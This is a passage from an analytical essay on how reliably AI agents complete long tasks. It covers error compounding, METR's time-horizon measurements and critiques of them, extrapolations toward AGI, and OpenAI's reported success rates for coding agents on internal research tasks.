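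In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner runs its own policy, and the expert then says what to do in the situations the learner reached. The loss grows only in proportion to T if the expert can recover from a mistake with limited further loss. Physical Intelligence's operators did something similar when they took over from a robot that was going wrong. Reinforcement learning also lets a program practice in the situations its own mistakes create.

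Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that plain copying can avoid the square too. As with Wang and colleagues' method, a longer record also contains more examples, so a learner that applies the same rule every day should make proportionally fewer mistakes per day. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the expected loss is at most about

R × log|Π| / n

if one leaves out constants. Here R is the most reward at stake in one attempt, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and n is the number of complete expert trajectories. If log|Π| is 10 and there are 1,000 diaries, the program loses about 1% of what is at stake, however many days each diary covers. When the reward is a single payment for a finished project, the horizon drops out completely. When each day can earn another 100 pounds, R grows with the number of days, so the loss grows in proportion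 to the horizon.

This result requires the learner's set of policies, Π, to include the expert's. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* proved that when a network can't represent the writers' behaviour exactly, the guarantee for next-token prediction gets worse with length. The learner must also use the same policy at every step. Otherwise log|Π| grows with the horizon, and the error bound again grows with the square of the horizon.

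The requirement that recordings be as long as the task may be the hardest to meet for long projects. Few companies have a thousand complete records of similar year-long projects. Training on shorter pieces may be a poor substitute, judging by the workflow experiment in the previous section.

### Models that see their own mistakes

LeCun's formula assumes that a mistake at step 10 doesn't make one at step 11 more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested language models on a task that requires no planning, so that only execution could fail. The model was given a dictionary that pairs words with numbers. In each turn it received one or more of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The dictionary contained all the knowledge the model needed, and turn 80 required the same kind of work as turn 2.

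Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single turn. That agrees with the optimistic reading of the formula. But the models' accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, which the formula doesn't allow for.

The growing length of the input could have caused this. To check, Sinha and colleagues wrote false histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model got the next turn wrong, an effect they call self-conditioning. This makes sense for a system that learned by continuing text, since a page with many errors is likely to contain more. Length also mattered, because accuracy fell somewhat after a long history without errors. Making the model larger didn't remove self-conditioning.

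When models reasoned before answering, they were about as accurate after a history containing errors as after one without them. They could also do far more additions in a single turn, with GPT-5 completing more than 1,000, while models that answered directly completed only a few.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also found that the error rate was not constant when models repeated a simple operation, such as replacing letters by a fixed rule. Accuracy held up to a certain length and then collapsed much faster than (1 − e)ⁿ would.

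Self-conditioning does the most damage in tasks where a few mistakes are tolerable. In the 20-choice lock, the first error ruins the attempt, so later errors don't matter. A shop can easily recover from one bad order in March, but not if it makes the April and May orders worse too. Both sets of experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Reasoning has since become standard, which should help, but an agent on a long job also reads its own summaries, where a mistake looks like an established fact.

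### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the simple formula to METR's tests, counting each minute that a person would need as a step. If an agent fails at a constant rate per minute, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

where T₅₀ is its 50% time horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive element. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

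The formula also fixes the horizon for every other success rate. The 80% time horizon is

T₈₀ = T₅₀ × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 × T₅₀

and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% one. Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, which has two adjustable numbers instead of one. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents aren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

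Newer models are a harder test of the formula. The measurements below are METR's. *tdko's Shortform*, by the LessWrong user tdo (2025), reports the ones for o3 and GPT-5. All the measurements use METR's original set of tasks except those for Opus 4.6, which use its larger successor.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by a constant rate | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
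| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | about 1 h 10 min |

The prediction is close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given how noisy the data are, but more than three times too high for both Opus models. Uncertainty about the 50% horizon can't explain this by itself. METR gave a 95% range of 110 to 1,268 minutes for Opus 4.5, and even at 110 minutes, the predicted 80% horizon would be 35 minutes, which is still too high.

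Part of the gap comes from how METR fitted its curves. METR (2026) reported in March that a mistake, since corrected, had made all the curves too flat and generally lowered the 80% horizons. Occasional failures on very easy tasks have the same effect. When METR refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. With a constant failure rate, a 50% horizon of 9 hours would imply an 80% horizon of 2.9 hours, so in this case failures on easy tasks account for much of the gap.

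Varied difficulty also widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half the tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon across all of them is 3 hours 14 minutes. If its failure rate were the same on every task, its 80% horizon would be 62 minutes, but it is actually 41 minutes because the hard tasks cause many failures in the first hour. Most of the successes on long tasks are on the easier kind, so the agent appears to become more reliable as it works, although its failure rate never changes within any task.

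### Does the failure rate really fall during a task?

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here s sets the overall scale, and k determines how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate stays constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9. For people it was about 0.37, and larger models were no closer to the human value than smaller ones. This curve and METR's fitted the data about equally well.

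This persuaded Ord, who gave up the constant rate in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The change doesn't fully account for Opus 4.5. Setting k to 0.6 lowers its predicted 80% horizon from 93 minutes to about 44, still well above the measured 27. Ord had expected the model to have a more human-like k, but the estimate was much like those for other models, which left him "pretty puzzled". He suggested that the data for any one model may be too noisy.

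People's results differ more clearly from a constant failure rate. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would give them a 0.4% chance of success on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better at repairing mistakes, but Ord also pointed out that the data combine people of different abilities, which would produce the same pattern even if nobody repaired anything.

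*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that this problem also affects the models' curves. A k below 1 can come from a failure rate that falls during each task, or from a mix of easy and hard tasks whose failure rates stay constant or even rise. No amount of data on single attempts can distinguish these two explanations.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether failures are random or depend on the task. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length. If it has an even chance on every task, two attempts at the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, both will succeed 50% of the time. METR's data are closer to the second case. Zhao cites an analysis by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian in which all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared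 with about 60% if the attempts were independent.

Many failures therefore seem to come from something the model can't do or regularly misunderstands, rather than from random slips. Training that supplies the missing skill might remove such a failure altogether, but retrying is less likely to fix it. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed 94% of the time. Four attempts won't help much if the model makes the same mistake in all of them.

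Zhao uses the repeated attempts to test whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour version. The horizon for succeeding twice would then be half the horizon for succeeding once. It would be shorter than half if the failure rate fell during the task, and longer than half if the rate rose.

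Zhao found no clear sign of a falling rate in any model. On METR's original tasks, the results suggested a rising rate for the five strongest models. On the newer tasks, they suggested a rising rate for three out of five models when Zhao compared only attempts made at different times, but for none of ten in a separate analysis limited to tasks that METR had timed with people. The method also assumes that harder tasks are equally common at every length, which the data can't confirm. Even a clear result could mean only that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people. To settle the question, researchers would have to test agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task. They could also insert errors to see whether the agents recover.

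The uncertainty matters most for work that has to be right nearly every time. According to Ord, Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and the data don't show which curve is right.

### Which mistakes an agent can repair

A system that repairs most of its mistakes can do as well as one that makes far fewer. If a system gets 1% of steps wrong but repairs nine mistakes out of ten, its uncorrected error rate is 0.1%, and it can complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. But if one mistake in 20 can't be undone, the rate never falls below 0.05%. Even if the system repairs all the others, it has at best an even chance of finishing a task of about 1,400 steps.

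Agents repair mistakes best when something outside the model reveals them, such as a crash or a failed test. Asking a model to review its own reasoning is much less dependable. Chen and colleagues cite research in which this didn't reliably improve answers unless the model had outside evidence to check them against. METR's repeated attempts suggest that a model that misread a contract the first time may well misread it again.

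Some mistakes also remove the information needed to notice them. Chen and colleagues describe a study of context compaction in which summaries dropped safety rules the agent had received at the start. The agent may later break one of these rules, and nothing in its input would show that it had.

Chen and colleagues treat the independence of errors as a useful starting assumption, but they find that long runs often go either well or badly wrong, with little in between. In the vending-machine tests, agents that broke down rarely recovered. Another study in their survey found measurable signs of trouble in coding agents' work before the agents failed. If software can detect such signs early enough, it can stop the agent and return to the last version that worked.

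Mistakes in code are easy to undo because programmers keep old versions. It is much harder to undo a mistake once an agent has paid a dishonest supplier or told customers that a product is unsafe. Waiting can also make a mistake permanent. A bakery that finds an error in its recipe after one day loses a day's work, but if it finds the error in January, it has missed the Christmas season. Ord notes that METR's tasks put few limits on resources and involve no other agents, so they include few mistakes of this kind.

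One precaution is to have a person approve irreversible decisions. If only five of a shop's 365 decisions in a year can't be reversed, the owner can review them all in an afternoon. But the agent has to recognise them first, and an email to a supplier that looks routine may be a binding order.

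## How long a task current systems can finish

In spring 2023, the best AI model could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes. By May 2026, according to METR's tests, the best model could complete at least half of those that take a skilled person 16 hours. Outsiders who reanalysed the data found a similar growth rate. The individual figures are much less certain, and any forecast of AGI from them depends on assumptions that nobody can yet test.

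### From a stopwatch to a horizon

The method comes from METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR chose to measure length because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than doing any single one. It calculates a horizon in four steps:

1. People with the relevant skills do the tasks, and METR records how long their successful attempts take. Where it has no recorded time for a task, it estimates one.
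2. An AI model attempts the same tasks, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic one, which falls smoothly from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones. For a task that takes a person time t, the chance of success is

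P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (log₂ T₅₀ − log₂ t)))

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. Suppose T₅₀ is 4 hours and β is 0.6. The model then succeeds on 77% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 48 minutes.

Most of the tasks involve software or research. The shortest take a person a few seconds. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives an example of a longer one, speeding up a Python program by running it on a graphics processor. This takes a specialist about eight hours.

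The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent runs. METR notes that a model that solves a task usually finishes much faster than a person. A long task can also give early feedback. For example, someone speeding up the Python program can time it again after every change.

### From minutes to at least 16 hours

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
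| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | beyond what the tests could measure reliably |

The first five rows are METR's figures from January 2026, before it corrected the fitting mistake in March. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026) gives the range for Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR was just as cautious about the result for Mythos Preview, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

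The ranges are wide because there are few long tasks. METR's January collection had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Suppose a model solves half of 31 tasks that each take 12 hours. By luck alone, its score could easily have been 32% or 68%. With the slope from the earlier example, scores in that range would give horizons from about 5 to 28 hours. The true uncertainty is larger, because several tasks may come from the same family and need the same skill. If a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls.

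The choice of tasks also affects the results. In January, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR had also moved to different testing software, but it attributes most of the difference to the tasks and to chance. Because newer models gained and older ones lost, growth looked faster. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 when measured since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 when measured since 2024, but remained 196 days when measured since 2019. METR considers the new collection better, but it accepts that the two collections measure slightly different things.

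Even the enlarged collection soon proved too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as "nearly saturated", and Mythos Preview reached its limit in May. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. They added tasks that they estimated would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, some abilities were still growing exponentially, although models did worse on tasks that require judgment.

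Adding longer tasks raises the limit on the task length METR can measure, but timing people on them is expensive. If three programmers each spend a month on a task, METR must pay for three months of work to time that one task. As of January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the other 26.

### How far to trust the human times

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Among other things, he objects that METR timed an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its own peers. If those people were unusually quick or slow, every horizon would be wrong.

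METR concedes part of this in a note on limitations written by one of the original paper's main authors. The people it timed were skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, but top engineers would have been faster. METR averaged their times using the geometric mean. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. Ordinary averages would have raised the times by about 25%.

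The main reply in the note is that these choices have little effect on the trend. The longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even a twofold error in the length of some tasks barely changes the slope. If METR had overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, every model's horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would be the same.

A reanalysis from November supports this reply. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

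METR ignores people's failed attempts when it estimates how long a task takes, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But a task that someone gives up on after six hours may take longer than that, so leaving out these attempts makes it look shorter. Counting them raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

The growth rate would be wrong, however, if the error changed with task length. Suppose METR gave its hardest tasks to its best programmers, who finished in 8 hours what would take most professionals 16. A model that could do half of those tasks would get a horizon of 8 hours instead of 16. The horizons of earlier models, which METR measured mainly on short tasks, would still be correct. Real progress would have been faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

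METR's estimates for long tasks raise a similar problem. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that if these estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. This matters more for the November update, which includes longer tasks.

### Tests that a program can score

Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, and he quotes METR's own list of how they differ from ordinary work. A program has to be able to score every result, which limits how open-ended a task can be and leaves little room for value judgments. According to METR, the tasks also lack other agents and tight limits on resources, which Ord noted too, and few have severe consequences for a single mistake.

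METR agrees that automatic scoring can make models look more capable than they are. Developers can use any task that a program can score for reinforcement learning. To avoid overestimating performance on real work, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies use for training, which it says is hard. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that this acceleration might not extend to other work.

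In May, Gary Marcus wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's chart covers only software tasks and isn't evidence about general intelligence. METR's own follow-up tests partly support his view. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. A model with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only three to eight minutes on those tasks. Even within software, how long a task takes isn't always a good guide to its difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job and a model's success, although better-paid jobs presumably take longer, and METR's author doesn't know why.

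Marcus also calls a 50% success rate a low bar. At 80%, Mythos Preview's horizon was about four hours, according to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. That is a quarter of its 50% horizon, a gap of two doublings. If the 80% horizon also doubles every four months, models reach any given task length at 80% about eight months later than at 50%.

The delay could be much longer for work that has to be right nearly every time. METR's note says that some jobs aren't worth automating below a 98% success rate, and that no one can estimate a 99% horizon from its data. Doing so would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, and if even 1% of them were broken or unfair, a perfect model could still appear to fall short. Marcus agrees with METR on this point, but he concludes that the panic was misplaced, while METR's author still considers the trend informative.

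### Extending the line to AGI

METR's original paper extended the trend and estimated that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. The same calculation now gives an earlier date. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, reaching 167 hours takes about 3.4 more doublings. That would happen around March 2028 if each doubling takes 196 days, July 2027 if it takes 131 days, and March 2027 if it takes 89 days. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings, which at the same rates gives a date between January 2028 and February 2030.

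Cautious extrapolations have recently been too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a January 2026 forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within a month, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. If that horizon doubled every four months from February, it would reach 68 hours by December.

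Treating a date from this calculation as a date for AGI assumes that growth continues at the same rate. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the computation developers paid for. A developer who raises that share from 1% to 50% gets fifty times as much computation for reinforcement learning even if total spending stays flat, but can do this only once. The November results show no clear slowdown by then, at least on tasks a program can check. Despite predicting a slowdown, the post put the odds of AGI within three years at about even.

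The calculation also treats every doubling as an equal amount of progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that nobody has a scale for AI ability on which each unit means the same improvement, the way each degree on a thermometer means the same change in temperature. Growth in ability could be exponential by one reasonable measure and slowing by another.

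In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) used METR's data from 26 AI systems to study how a task's difficulty for AI relates to the time it takes humans. He fitted a curve rather than a straight line. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for these systems than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

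This accounts for part of the growth in 2023 and 2024, when the best models were passing through that range, but it can't account for the growth since. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024, already beyond the flat part. Going from there to 16 hours in May 2026 took about 4.6 doublings, or one every 3.7 months.

Finally, one has to decide what length of task counts as AGI, and assume that METR's tasks represent the rest of paid work. Ngo's one-year grade covers most kinds of intellectual work, including founding a company, while METR's chart covers software and research tasks that a program can score. A one-year horizon on the chart would show that AI can replace a year of a programmer's labour on such tasks, but not that it can make decisions whose results arrive a year later. Naam argues that the chart already exaggerates what AI can do inside AI companies, whose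 own records show much shorter tasks.

### Why growth might become faster than exponential

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that the trend should bend upwards. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, and someone who can run a one-year project can generally run a two-year one, so there is no length at which skilled people in general stop being able to do the work. An AI system that could do everything they can would have no limit either. Exponential growth eventually passes every finite length, but the length it has reached is still finite at any given time. So if such a system is ever to exist, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

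People also have a limit in METR's data, succeeding about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. This is weak evidence against the argument, because many of them failed for reasons unrelated to the task. A better objection is that even experts fail at some kinds of long work more often than not. If two out of three experienced founders fail, a system as good as they are would never reach a 50% success rate at founding companies, yet it could still replace them. AGI also doesn't need an unlimited horizon. If no paid project takes one person more than ten years, a ten-year horizon is enough, and ordinary exponential growth can reach it.

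The argument is therefore more persuasive about the distant future than about when the bend begins, and forecasts depend heavily on the timing. Suppose the next doubling takes D months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

D × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d) months

If d is below 1, the total time never exceeds D/(1 − d), however many doublings there are. With D at four months and d at 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours.

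| Each doubling takes | Months to one working month | Months to one working year | Months to ten working years | Months to no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 12 | 21 | 26 | 40 |
| the same time | 14 | 28 | 41 | never |
| 10% more time than the last | 15 | 38 | 67 | never |

The three assumptions give dates only three months apart for when systems can finish tasks of one working month. Single estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two or more, so it would be hard to tell from measurements by then which assumption is right. For tasks of ten working years, the dates are more than three years apart. METR's note reports the same sensitivity in the AI Futures Project's actual model. Changing one parameter, the Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor, moves the arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for setting that parameter.

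The project's first forecast was too fast, at least in its best-known form. In 2025 the project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Naam reports that the accompanying chart showed models completing months-long tasks by late 2026 and tasks of more than a year by the end of 2027. He cites Benjamin Todd's estimate that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which Todd inferred from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rather than measuring directly. A two-month task takes about 330 hours, so by this estimate the models are about three doublings behind the chart, or a year at the current rate. The forecasters have since revised their dates more than once.

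Their latest revision moves the date earlier again. In November 2026, Kokotajlo wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster, would apparently happen in 2027 after all. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls METR's report on Anthropic the most influential new evidence behind such warnings. It also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She added that the debate most urgently needed more and better evidence.

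In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the general shift towards earlier dates but worries that some people are overreacting, and he thinks the AI Futures Project has gone too far. He puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. Unless there is a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many of those now changing their forecasts should have done so months ago, because the companies' earlier statements about their own progress largely matched METR's report. He also notes that small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can produce very different dates.

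The report on Anthropic gives a more concrete reason for d to fall below 1 than the argument about people's unlimited horizons. If AI makes research twice as fast, a doubling that would have taken four months takes two. But if each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, it still takes four months. METR's study estimated how much faster Anthropic's scores were rising in 2026, but it couldn't show how much research a doubling will need once the tasks take a year.

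## Whether measured horizons carry over to real work

At OpenAI, AI agents working without help finish fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's chart suggests they should finish far more, since by May the best model could do at least half of the 16-hour tasks in METR's tests. The size of the gap depends on whose working time one counts, which tasks people hand over and how reliable an agent has to be. The gap is hardest to explain away for work that nobody can check quickly.

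### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI published its first figures on 6 September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). They cover tasks that its research staff gave to coding agents as part of their work, rather than tasks designed as tests. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would take, and used an AI system to judge whether the agents succeeded. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine.

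Leaving out the unclear cases can change the measured success rate substantially. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the published success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Open-ended tasks, such as judging whether an idea is worth pursuing, probably have unclear outcomes more often. If so, even a record of real work overrepresents tasks that are easy to check.

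The September success rates included tasks in which a person had stepped in, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with the need for intervention because OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction.

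OpenAI changed its method for its second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), and estimated how often agents succeed on their own.

| Time a person would need | Success without help, March | Success without help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rise may therefore reflect different tasks as well as better agents.

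Success also varied more between kinds of work than between March and October. The figures below come from OpenAI's report, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The broad categories of communication, analysis and research infrastructure may include some of the others.

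| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google

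In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam converts the companies' data into 80% time horizons. He estimates about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising the company's own figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. He estimates about nine minutes for Google, based on a similar chart it published when it announced its Gemini 4 Argon model.

He compares these with horizons he estimates from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the index. The resulting estimates, roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, are 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons he compares them with. He adds that *AI 2027*'s original chart was more than 100 times too high.

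METR hasn't measured an 80% horizon of nine hours for any model, so part of the gap depends on the extrapolation. The gaps would be 15-fold and 27-fold against the four-hour horizon METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview. That comparison is also flawed, because Mythos Preview comes from a different company and is older than the models OpenAI used in October. The gap is large either way, and Newsroom America reports that OpenAI itself found its models did worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

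Naam acknowledges that exponential growth would soon make up for a 33-fold gap. That is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. But he argues that the horizon for real work is growing much more slowly than that, so the gap is widening.

### Whose time, and which tasks

METR's task lengths are roughly how long a generally skilled programmer needs. Naam notes that an expert in the task's field might be up to ten times as fast. For example, if a flour delivery fails to arrive, a new shop manager might need 100 minutes to find the contract, work out whom to call and arrange a replacement, while an owner who has dealt with the supplier for years might need ten.

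If OpenAI's estimates are like the owner's time, a task OpenAI puts at 16 minutes could count as 160 minutes on METR's scale. That factor of ten would shrink the gaps of 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. But ten is the upper end of the estimate, and a factor of three would leave gaps of about 11 and 14.

This correction makes the two sets of data agree better, but it doesn't make agents more useful to OpenAI. An employer who wants to replace an experienced worker must compare the agent with that worker, not with a capable newcomer. Much of that worker's speed comes from learning on the job, which Patel thinks agents can't do.

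Ambiguous requests further complicate the comparison. Lee points out that in a workplace, it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change along the way, and people may disagree about the quality of the result. A human colleague would often ask a question, but an agent that needs to ask one may not count as succeeding without help. OpenAI's success rates would be easier to interpret alongside those of people who received the same written requests but couldn't ask questions.

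The choice of tasks can also distort the trend. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of easy three-hour tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never improve. If researchers raise the share of easy tasks they give the agents from 26% to 72%, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%, as in OpenAI's data.

The available evidence suggests that people have been giving agents more demanding tasks. In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers were giving agents longer and more high-level tasks than before. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar change among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share who made at least one request that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. If researchers also gave agents harder tasks within each time band, the true improvement was larger than the published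 one. But people also learn which tasks agents are good at, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect was stronger. OpenAI could find out by giving the October agents a sample of the March tasks.

Success on delegated tasks is also weak evidence of how well agents would do the work people keep for themselves. Through August, very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote was high-level planning, so even an agent that finished every task it received would have left most of that planning to people.

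### Fast growth at 50%, slow growth at 80%

OpenAI's figures can support either side of the argument about growth, depending on the required success rate. For a rough calculation, we can treat the two time bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints, and draw a curve like METR's through them.

| | March | October | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
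| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as METR's. The 80% horizon hardly grew, which is the pattern Naam describes. The two differ because success rose proportionally more on longer tasks. This flattened the curve of success rate against task length, and on a flat curve the success rate reaches 80% only at much shorter tasks.

The 80% figures are less reliable because they lie far below the shortest task in either band. The October figure matches Naam's partly by luck, since he adjusted OpenAI's data and this calculation uses it unadjusted.

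An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could finish as written. If one request in five is like that, agents that succeed on 46% and 35% of all tasks succeed on about 58% and 44% of the possible ones. Redrawing the curve with those numbers raises October's 50% horizon from 2.2 hours to 4.1, and its 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 44. Naam writes that the uncertainty about such tasks changes none of his main conclusions by much. That is fair for the conclusion that a gap exists, but less convincing for growth, because a fixed share of impossible tasks holds down the 80% horizon however much the agents improve.

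The 80% horizon will take eight years to grow 33-fold if it doubles every 19 months, or about two years if it starts to grow as fast as the 50% horizon. Seven months of data from one company is too little to show which is more likely, and Google's figures cover only a single period.

Which success rate matters depends on how easily someone can check the work. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task and has to do it from scratch if the agent fails. At a success rate of 46%, the agent saves 83 minutes on average, less the time spent checking. The researcher therefore gains 73 minutes if checking takes 10 minutes, but loses seven if it takes 90. TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work at OpenAI can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, so a 90-minute check is plausible.

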